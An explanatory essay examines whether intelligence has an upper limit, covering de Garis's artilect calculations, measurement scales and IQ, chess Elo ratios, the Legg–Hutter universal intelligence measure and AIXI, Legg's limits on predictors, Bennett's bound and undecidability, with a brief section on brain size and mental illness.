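# Can Intelligence Grow Without Limit, and Do Very Large Brains Tend Toward Mental Illness?

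## What do believers in vastly greater machine minds claim?

An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than humans. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, coined the word in the late 1980s and has argued ever since that people could build such machines this century. In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, he wrote that they would have "mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level". His claim is at one extreme of a disagreement about whether intelligence can keep growing. Other writers hold that intelligence has a maximum, or that a brain has a best size and works worse beyond it. Separately, some people suspect that very large brains tend toward mental illness.

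De Garis came to the question as a builder of artificial brains. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* describes the CAM-Brain Machine, a special-purpose computer that de Garis designed in Japan. It entered the Guinness Book of World Records as the largest artificial brain. The machine evolved small networks of simulated brain cells by trial and selection, and it could handle about 75 million cells. Its results were modest; in 2001 his team could evolve a network that detected whether a line was moving up or down. De Garis is best known for forecasting a war late this century between people who want artilects and people who fear them, with billions of dead. The forecast assumes that artilects are possible, and he argues for that mainly with arithmetic.

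### From an atom to an asteroid

He first made the case in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), using almost no numbers. He pointed out that genes fix the design of a human brain, while an artilect would have "no obvious limit" on the components it could add to itself. It could also experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that worked, redesigning itself faster as it became smarter.

De Garis gave the numbers in a book manuscript, also called *The Artilect War* (2001). He started from Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. De Garis extended the trend to about 2020, when he expected a single atom to hold one bit, a 0 or a 1. An atom in its normal state would stand for 0, and an atom with an electron raised to a higher energy would stand for 1. No such memory was on sale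 by the end of 2020, but his argument requires only that someone build one eventually. An object the size of an apple contains about a trillion trillion (10²⁴) atoms, so an apple-sized memory of this kind would hold about that many bits.

Heat is the main obstacle to building anything larger. Ordinary computers erase information as they work, and in the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information gives off heat. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits of a chip, takes in two bits and puts out one, so it loses information at every step. Such circuits, packed at atomic density, would get hot enough to explode. De Garis's solution is reversible computing, in which every gate has as many outputs as inputs. The machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to its starting point without erasing anything. A computer that gave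 off almost no heat could be a solid block instead of a flat chip, and if physics permits that, de Garis saw no reason in principle why the block could not be as large as an asteroid. He estimated the capacity of such a machine at 10⁴⁰ bits.

De Garis compares this with a brain by counting neurons. A neuron is a nerve cell that fires, or sends out a brief electrical pulse, when the signals it receives from other cells add up to enough. Neurons connect at synapses, some of which push the receiving cell towards firing while others hold it back. *The brain and the web*, an essay comparing brains with computer networks, estimates that each neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Much of learning consists of changes in synapse strength. De Garis allows a trillion bits for simulating one neuron, which he thinks may be too generous, and takes a brain to have 10¹⁰ neurons. By these figures,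 one brain needs 10²² bits, and the asteroid has room for 10¹⁸ brains.

The machine would also be fast. By his figures, nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second at most, while electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about a million times faster. An artilect only as clever as a person could therefore complete a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds. However, this calculation leaves out the distance signals must travel, which may be hundreds of kilometres in a large asteroid but is only the width of a skull in a human brain.

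The "trillions of trillions" come from another calculation, in the 2008 paper, which counts operations per second instead of stored bits. For the brain, de Garis multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ synapses each and 10 bits a second at each synapse, which gives 10¹⁶ bits a second. For the machine, he supposes that an atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ of a second. A hand-held device with 10²⁴ atoms would then make 10³⁹ switches a second. De Garis gives the figure as roughly 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times the brain's rate. For the asteroid, he gives 10⁵² switches a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

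The figures vary from one text to the next. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, a short essay from 2001, gives the asteroid 10³⁶ atoms but 10⁵⁵ switches a second, which would take 10⁴⁰ atoms at his switching speed. He gives the brain a trillion neurons in 1990, tens of billions in the book and 100 billion in the essay. A rocky body with 10⁴⁰ atoms would also be only about six kilometres across, far smaller than the asteroids he describes. These errors matter little, because the gap between brain and machine is so wide that an error of ten thousandfold barely narrows it. It is harder to settle whether switching atoms and signalling synapses do comparable work, and whether "trillions of times" more intelligent means anything.

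### From capacity to intelligence

De Garis wrote in the 2001 essay that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence, but they are prerequisites". In his 2008 paper he gave the example of the top supercomputers, which were already close to his estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ bits a second, but were nowhere near intelligent by human standards. He therefore concluded that the artilect would be godlike "if the artilect can be made intelligent". In the paper's outline he promised a proof that artilects will have vastly greater mental capacities, but he gave only a ratio of bit rates.

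De Garis's main reason for expecting someone to meet the condition is that evolution has already built intelligent, conscious creatures out of ordinary molecules, so it can be done. He told Goertzel that "real AI" was still decades away because nobody yet knew how memory or ideas work in a brain. He said molecule-sized robots would one day let neuroscientists find out, and engineers would copy what they found.

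That reasoning leads to a machine as clever as a person. To go further, he proposes in the book plotting IQ against whatever features of the brain go with high IQ, such as the number of connections per neuron in certain regions, and then extending the line. This is probably the least argued step in the case. A line that fits the human range could keep rising beyond it, flatten out or turn down, and the human data alone cannot show which.

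In a 2026 interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (summarised by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*), de Garis still spoke of minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than human ones. He now looks beyond atomic-scale engineering to "femtotech", engineering at the scale of the atomic nucleus. He was also impressed by today's AI systems, which he treats almost as intellectual companions.

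Those systems were not developed in the way he had described, with molecular robots exploring the brain. A current AI model is a very large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute. Engineers measure it in operations, and they measure a machine's speed in operations per second. A trained model needs more compute each time somebody uses it.

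Researchers who build such models also expect them to pass the human level, though they argue more cautiously. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. A factor of 10²⁴ would take 24 years, but Genewein and colleagues do not extrapolate that far, and they warn that each yearly factor is uncertain. They also list advantages of digital minds over biological ones that increase as compute grows. Operators can copy a digital mind exactly, including its memories, pause it, move it to a better computer, and let its copies share what they have learned. Genewein and colleagues think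 it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, but they expect diminishing returns or hard limits on compute to determine how far it gets. As a rough bar for superintelligence, they suggest a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which is still very far short of an artilect.

Other believers fall in between. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, wrote in *Brain limits*, around 1990, that a desktop computer making 10²⁵ elementary operations a second would match "a billion to a trillion human beings", provided someone wrote the software. A more recent argument, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, concerns speed alone. The web page accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while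 even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one nerve pulse, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person on existing hardware. Any improvement in the quality of its thinking would add to that advantage.

### Three possible answers

Grant the believers their hardware, and three things could still happen as a mind gets bigger.

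A machine's intelligence might grow without limit, even if each gain takes more effort than the last. De Garis's claim does not strictly require unlimited growth, since 10³⁶ is finite and the claim could still hold if the limit were well above it. In 1990 he accepted one sort of limit. A machine that rewrites its own mind must judge each change by some standard, and de Garis saw that the structures at the top of its design would have nothing above them to judge changes to them.

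There may instead be a ceiling that no mind can exceed, however many resources it has. The philosopher Colin McGinn takes this view in *Limits of Intelligence* (2025). He imagines a species that makes a race of superior beings look like amoebas, then another that does the same to that species, and finds the series far-fetched. He concludes that intelligence does not belong on a scale that can be extended indefinitely, and he compares its limit to the speed of light. As it stands, this is an intuition about a thought experiment. A ceiling on intelligence needs a definition of what is being limited, as physicists have for the speed of light. Its height would matter too, because a ceiling just above the cleverest human would refute de Garis's claim and a very distant one would not.

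The remaining possibility is that there is a best brain size, beyond which a larger brain performs worse because of the way brains carry signals. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of perception, language and planning. Beneath it lies most of the white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, with a fatty insulation that speeds their signals. In a larger brain the fibres are longer, so signals arrive later. Thicker fibres are faster, but they take up room, which makes the brain larger again. Douglas Fox writes in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that a signal takes more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's.

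Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, modelled these trade-offs and concluded that the human brain is close to the best that neurons can do. The optimum in their model was about twice the present volume, but reaching it would bring little gain. They set no such limit for computers, which they expected to keep improving exponentially for a considerable time. So even if brains made of neurons have a best size, machines made of silicon could still be much more intelligent.

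### The suspicion about mental illness

Cochrane and colleagues also concluded that the human brain is within 10 to 20 per cent of the maximum it can reach before people suffer "anatomical and/or mental deficiencies and disabilities". Their calculations deal with heat, blood vessels and signal delays, and include no data on patients. They may not have meant illness, since a "mental deficiency" could be slower thinking.

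Clinicians diagnose a mental disorder when a disturbance of thought, mood or behaviour causes serious distress or interferes with ordinary life. Depression brings lasting low mood and loss of interest. In bipolar disorder, periods of depression alternate with periods of abnormally high energy and mood. Schizophrenia involves hallucinations, false beliefs that evidence does not shift, and disorganised thinking. De Garis calls himself "schizophrenic" about building artilects, but he means only that he is torn, which the diagnosis does not describe.

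None of these conditions is the same as low intelligence, and none can be diagnosed from head size. Researchers measure brain size in cubic centimetres, intelligence with tests and mental disorder by diagnosis. Even if people with larger brains scored slightly higher on tests, and people with higher scores fell ill slightly more often, it would not follow that people with larger brains fall ill more often, because two weak correlations do not imply a third.

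## What would it mean to be a trillion times more intelligent?

De Garis's trillion trillion is the ratio of a machine's rate of operation to a brain's. It is a claim about intelligence only if one level of intelligence can be a multiple of another, as one weight or length can. Many things that people measure with numbers don't have this property.

### Ranks and ratios

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how freely we can change their numbers without losing information. Geologists grade minerals by hardness, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, according to which mineral scratches which. Any other rising series of numbers would work as well, because the grades record only an order. Stevens called this an ordinal scale, and it gives no grounds for saying that diamond is ten times as hard as talc.

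A Celsius thermometer gives more information because every degree is a step of the same size. This makes its scale an interval scale, but its zero is a convention. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. "Twice" needs a true zero, and a scale that has one is called a ratio scale. Length, weight, duration and counts of objects are all measured on ratio scales, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

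Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal. He thought intelligence tests "try to approximate interval scales", and he noted that psychologists can use the tests without defining zero intelligence.

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, began as a ratio of ages. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as an average twelve-year-old scored 200. Modern testers instead compare each person's raw score with those of other people of about the same age, and place it on a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 per cent of people's scores, and 130 is higher than about 98 per cent.

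On that curve, the top person among eight billion has an IQ of about 195. A score of 200 would mean coming first among roughly 76 billion people, more than nine times the number alive today. It would not mean being twice as intelligent as someone who scores 100. Coming first among a trillion trillion people would take an IQ of only about 253. Real tests can't measure scores nearly this high, because testers calibrate them on far smaller samples.

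This is a problem for de Garis's plan to plot IQ against features of the brain and extend the line. Above an IQ of roughly 195, there are no people left to rank, so the scores have no meaning.

A ratio scale for a mental quantity is possible. Stevens helped make one for loudness by having listeners judge how many times louder one tone was than another. A ratio scale for intelligence would require a way to establish that one mind exceeds a second by the same factor as the second exceeds a third, and researchers have no accepted method for doing that.

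### A trillionfold advantage at chess

Chess skill can be measured on a scale where one player is several times as strong as another, because the scale is based on the results of games between players. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A player with three times an opponent's strength wins, on average, three games for each one lost, with a draw counting as half a win.

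As the philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, with constants added to match an older rating system. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each tenfold increase in strength adds the same 400 points. A trillion is twelve tens multiplied together, so a player a trillion times as strong as another would be rated 12 × 400 = 4,800 points higher. De Garis's trillion trillion would be 9,600 points.

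No two chess players today are a trillion times apart in strength. The lowest United States Chess Federation rating is 100, and the highest a human has reached on the international list is 2,882. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), which reports results from a group that plays chess programs against one another, gives the top program 3,829 points on one list and 4,101 on another. Taken at face value, these ratings make the best programs between two billion and ten billion times as strong as the weakest rated beginner. They would need another 800 to 1,100 points to be a trillion times as strong.

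Those figures are rough, since each rating list has its own zero point. The same program, Stockfish 18, had 3,829 points on the first list and 4,093 on the second. Only gaps within one list mean much, and the beginner is on neither list. No one has tested the figure of two billion lost games directly. It comes from chaining together smaller gaps, from beginner to club player to master to machine.

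At a thousand games a day, the weaker side would wait nearly three million years for its first win in a trillionfold mismatch and nearly three thousand years in a billionfold one. Both waits are far longer than a human lifetime, so nobody watching the games could tell the mismatches apart.

The scale also has a top, because no one can play better than perfectly. Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, guesses in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that the top is at about 4,000 points. Friedel thinks that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough. A sufficiently strong player could then always get at least a draw, however clever the opponent.

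Results near the top partly fit this idea. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a test from January 2026 in which Stockfish played 27,000 games against other programs, drawing 16,705 (62 per cent), winning 8,937 and losing 1,358. Its wins show that its opponents were still some way from perfect. Sixteen programs on one of Banks's published lists already have more than 4,000 points, but this has more to do with where that list sets its zero than with Friedel's argument. Other extrapolations put the top higher. If the share of draws keeps rising with rating at its past rate, every game would end in a draw at about 5,200 points. A top of 5,200 would make it just about possible to be a trillion times as strong as a beginner rated 100, which Friedel's guess rules out.

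Playing strength in chess has a finite limit. Suppose a player picks legal moves at random, with about 35 to choose from on each of 40 turns. By luck, that player will play perfectly in at least one game out of 35⁴⁰, or about 10⁶². A perfect opponent can therefore be at most about 10⁶² times as strong. Longer games would raise the limit, but it would stay finite.

### The same progress on different scales

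Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, and some papers contrast this with exponential progress in other fields. Ord objects that the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The contrast may come only from the choice of units, and there is often little discussion of which units are the natural ones.

His clearest example compares the percentage of answers a system gets right with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Counting tasks instead of hours makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose an AI system makes a tenth as many mistakes each year as the year before, and then stops making any.

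| | Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure | Logarithm of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 99% | 100 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| Year 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 4 |
| After the last mistake | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The success percentage is levelling off, but the number of tasks per failure is growing exponentially, and its logarithm is rising in a straight line. When the machine stops failing, the percentage reaches 100 and the other two measures jump to infinity, though nothing about the machine itself has become infinite.

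Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

He applies the point to a measure that AI researchers often quote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's test. The system could still be worse than a person at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system could be far better at harder problems.

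Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows how to convert any score that has a maximum into one that can grow without limit. Let *I* be a chess program's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. The formula 1/(1 − *I*) converts it to a scale with no maximum. A score of 0.5 becomes 2, a score of 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the result goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. (The tasks per failure in the table come from the same formula, with the share of correct tasks as *I*.) A program that improved from 0.5 to 0.9999999999995 would become a trillion times more intelligent on the new scale but not quite twice as intelligent on the old one.

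Hutter finds the old scale more plausible for chess, since a gain of 0.001 seems small anywhere on it. He is more cautious about universal intelligence, his own general measure, which also runs from 0 to 1. Among rivals who are all close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide who survives. In that case, a scale that stretches out the top end would be a better guide to the outcome.

So the choice of scale can determine whether there is a ceiling, as well as the size of a multiple. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Chess strength and its logarithm are similar, so either both can grow forever or neither can. Time between failures and percentage correct are not similar. Anyone arguing about whether intelligence has a limit therefore needs to specify how they are measuring it.

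Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By that definition, intelligence is capability per unit of input, and the inputs can include compute. De Garis's 10⁵² switches a second would then count as an input. A machine that needed a trillion times a brain's compute to do what a person does would count as much less intelligent than the person.

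### Faster, more numerous or better

Extra compute can make a mind run faster, support more minds, or let a mind think better thoughts. De Garis's figures are mostly about speed and number. His 30-second doctorate is an ordinary student's work sped up, and his asteroid with room for 10¹⁸ brains is an increase in the number of minds.

To separate speed from intelligence, Hutter imagines a society of simulated people living in a simulated world. Its operators add compute to speed up the people and their surroundings equally. The inhabitants cannot notice the change, because their thoughts still keep pace with the events around them. They make the same decisions and the same mistakes. If they can observe the outside world, they see it slow down, and the people there seem slower "but not dumber". An outside observer sees the society speed up, but its members are no more intelligent than before.

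The result changes if the operators speed up only the thinker. It then has more time to consider each thing it observes, which should lead to better decisions. But it also gets less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. De Garis's fast student might finish the thinking for a thesis in 30 seconds, but the experiments would still take years if they depended on growing cells or waiting for a telescope.

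If the extra compute goes into more inhabitants, each one has the same resources as before, so individual intelligence stays bounded, though a larger society may well make more inventions per year. Hutter grants that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it is not obvious how much a colony's intelligence increases as it grows. He also sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part in them.

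He illustrates better thinking by comparing species. "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs", he writes, and dogs are more intelligent than worms in the same way, even if nobody can say exactly what the difference is. This ranks the species without saying how many times more intelligent one is than another. Someone can reasonably believe that machines will be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs without being able to put a number on either gap.

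The line between speed and quality is not sharp. A faster chess program can look further ahead in the same time and play better moves. Many AI methods also improve with more computing time, and on simple, well-defined problems some of them reach the best possible answer if they run for long enough. Hutter notes that on more realistic problems, where the system has to learn, they tend to level off below the best answer. Multiplying speed by the same factor therefore adds different amounts of intelligence on different problems.

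De Garis's defenders can fairly reply that compute, speed and the number of tasks solved have true zeros, so their multiples are meaningful by Stevens's test. According to ChatGPT figures quoted by Friedel, the fastest supercomputer of 2026 does nearly 14 billion times as many operations a second as the Cray-1, the fastest of 1976, and that ratio would be the same in any units. Merkle's "billion to a trillion human beings" was a comparison of this kind, as is the threshold for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues set in experts and years.

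Such multiples could matter enormously even though they are not multiples of intelligence. Several recent economic models of AI research track the total work AI systems can do, which is their compute multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Ord calls rapid growth in this quantity a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound on what might happen, since the same systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

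Another weakness of counting solved tasks is that the count depends on which tasks are on the list. A trillion copies of a chess beginner could finish a trillion games in the time one beginner takes to finish one, but they would lose nearly all of them if they played Stockfish.

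## Does the theory of intelligence contain a maximum?

Intelligence certainly has a maximum in some small worlds. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where the only goal is to win or, failing that, to draw. Several strategies for the game never lose, and programs have learned them by playing against themselves. Nobody in that world could behave more intelligently than a player who follows one of these strategies, and even a trillion times more compute would only produce the same moves sooner.

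Chess has a perfect strategy too, but nobody can use it. A program would have to follow every possible line of play to the end, note who wins, and work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. That procedure takes a few lines to write down, but no existing computer could finish running it. Players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect player of the board game Go. One can easily invent games that even a computer made from all the matter within reach could not play perfectly.

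The real world is far more complex than a board game, and Hutter allows that intelligence in it may have no upper limit. Settling the question requires a measure of intelligence that covers every world at once.

### A score across all possible worlds

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. After each action, it receives a new observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. In one example, two coins are in the air and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and adjusts its guess. But if the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, so no agent, however intelligent,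 can expect to win more than half the rounds.

Universal intelligence combines an agent's results in all such environments into one score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. *E* is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance.

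*K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has very high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.

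The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10 because it follows from the simpler rule.

The score has an upper bound because no agent can earn more than 1 in any environment, and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. Each environment's weight equals the chance of writing its program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a given 10-bit program, that chance is 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so only one program can come up in any run of tosses, and the chances cannot add up to more than 1.

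As with chess, a different scale could make the top score infinite, but the same agent would still be at the top. Specialized agents score far lower. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards, and mostly repeats them, scores higher.

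### The best possible agent

Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest score, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI begins by treating every environment in the set as possible and the simpler ones as more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments that fit the evidence badly and discards those that contradict it. For each available action, it then calculates the probability and total reward of every future that could follow in every remaining environment. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward and repeats the process after the next observation.

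Even AIXI would not always succeed, because the best choice given the available information can still be fatal. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each one and asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note only by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note every intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says it then. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say "No" and live.

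Nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would mean checking all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Even if that problem were solved, working through every possible future would take far too much computation to be practical.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less, so an agent's early actions determine almost all of its score. A program could store a table of what AIXI would do in its first thousand or million steps and act at random afterwards. Such a table exists for any number of steps, but no general procedure could fill it in, because that would amount to computing AIXI. The measure therefore has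 an upper limit, but for every computer program there is another that scores higher.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems can only approximate. They add that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the method that trains an AI model, not with the trained model. A more specialised method may well beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the range of tasks is broad enough and both methods learn from the same data.

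A ceiling matters to de Garis's claim only if people are near it, and nobody has measured a human score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might do worse than some learning programs because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Hutter doubts that people are close to the ceiling but "cannot rule it out either". He notes that behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once someone identified the right goal. If people were close to the ceiling, they could follow the activity of a far faster machine society by recording it and replaying it slowly.

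### A different reference machine, a different winner

The shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, which the theory sets by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Theorists used to think that this choice hardly mattered. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed amount. For a system that only predicts, the switch causes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

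For a system that acts, the choice of reference machine can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter start with any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as doing nothing. They design a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that looks normal until the agent breaks the rule, after which its reward is zero forever. They call this going to hell. On this machine, AIXI starts out assigning that world a high probability. While it obeys the rule, everything it observes fits that world exactly as well as the normal one, so it never learns that the punishment isn't real.

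Suppose AIXI gives the threat a probability of 99 per cent. Its expected reward from disobeying is then at most about 1 per cent of the maximum. It will obey the rule, however poor, as long as its expected reward from obeying is higher than that. If the rule is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

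Manipulating the measure has the same effect as manipulating the agent. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI on some reference machine. The original AIXI scores close to zero on some reference machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a definition of a natural reference machine that excludes such rigged machines, and one serious attempt, by Markus Müller in 2010, failed. Requiring short translation programs doesn't help much either, because with a 99 per cent threat, a program for an ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged one. We would also still have to make an arbitrary choice of the machine that everything else has to translate into.

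Two economists, Dominitz and Manski (2025), raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also point out that averaging over possible worlds is only one reasonable way to choose under uncertainty. A cautious agent might instead compare each action with the best one available in each world, then pick the action whose worst shortfall is smallest. That rule needs no weights, and a different agent could rank highest under it.

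The damage to AIXI comes from its failure to try things out, so the obvious repair is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and mentions one such repair, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if that world were real. Leike and Hutter discuss a different exploring agent, whose average shortfall eventually shrinks to nothing on any reference machine. This agent has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. It could also eliminate its shortfall by falling into an inescapable trap, because even the best possible behaviour there earns almost nothing.

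So a maximum exists for each reference machine, but the theory has no neutral way to choose among them. This weakens any claim that AIXI is the one perfect mind, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence is unlimited, since every version of the score has an upper limit of 1.

### Stronger predictors must be more complex

AIXI's definition fits on a few lines, and a computable method that was equally short and general would be very valuable. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no such method exists. He studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He set no limit on the programs' time, memory or data.

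Every computable predictor fails on some sequence. If each digit of a sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses, the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is just the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Simple predictors therefore fail on some simple sequences. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more. Legg also showed that for every *n* there is such a predictor only slightly more complex than this, so a longer program can always give a stronger predictor.

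His other main result is that beyond a certain *n*, nobody can prove that a particular program learns all sequences of that complexity. He put this limit at around 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of machine and rules of proof. Legg concluded that the search for very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental.

The theorem matters less in practice than it first seems to. Legg also found one simple predictor that learns every sequence a program can generate in time that at most doubles with each digit. The sequences that demand complex predictors take even longer to generate. Legg calls them practically impossible to compute, so people are unlikely to meet many of them in nature. But the simple predictor is extremely slow, because it runs every program up to a certain length to guess a single digit. For the sequences people are likely to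 meet, running time is therefore a more serious obstacle than the complexity of the predictor.

### A rival bound

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that the trouble with AIXI is a sign of a wider mistake. He says researchers treat intelligence as a property of software, although what software does depends on the hardware that runs it. He compares this mistake to Descartes's belief that an immaterial mind steers the body through a gland in the brain.

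Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to learn from few examples. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because even a lookup table makes accurate predictions with enough examples. His rule for learning is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". Suppose a red button has opened a door on a Monday and a Tuesday. One explanation is that the button opens the door, and another is that it opens the door on Mondays and Tuesdays. Both fit, but by Bennett's rule the first is better because it covers more cases. The number of cases an explanation covers doesn't depend on its wording, so the rule avoids the problem of choosing a programming language.

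How intelligent a system can be depends on its body. Every physical system can register only a limited set of facts, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. For example, a robot without a calendar cannot have a theory about Mondays. The least specific correct explanation in the vocabulary best suited to a task sets the upper bound for that task. Bennett says the bound is unattainable in practice, because real systems have finite vocabularies and a very large vocabulary can make learning intractable.

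The bound also rests on an arbitrary assumption, that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett makes it because otherwise the environment would favour some goals over others, but it is as much an assumption about the world as Occam's razor. He expects human-level AI to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, but he gives no figure for the limit. A machine the size of an asteroid could have a gigantic vocabulary, so de Garis could accept the bound and keep his claim. He would find it harder to answer Bennett's observation that more intelligence is not always useful. Making people more intelligent would probably not improve their driving, and no system, however intelligent, can find meaning in random noise.

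### Questions that no mind can answer

There are problems that no reasoner can solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that obtains a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite. Legg's predictors fail for the same reason.

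Machines have often done things people said they never would, such as beating a top professional at Go. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) still thinks that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute anything that Turing's idealised computer cannot. He regards these as the same limit. As far as physicists know, a quantum computer could simulate any physical process, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though it might take exponentially longer. By this reasoning, even throwing particles into a black hole and decoding the radiation that comes out would not compute anything that Turing's computer could not.

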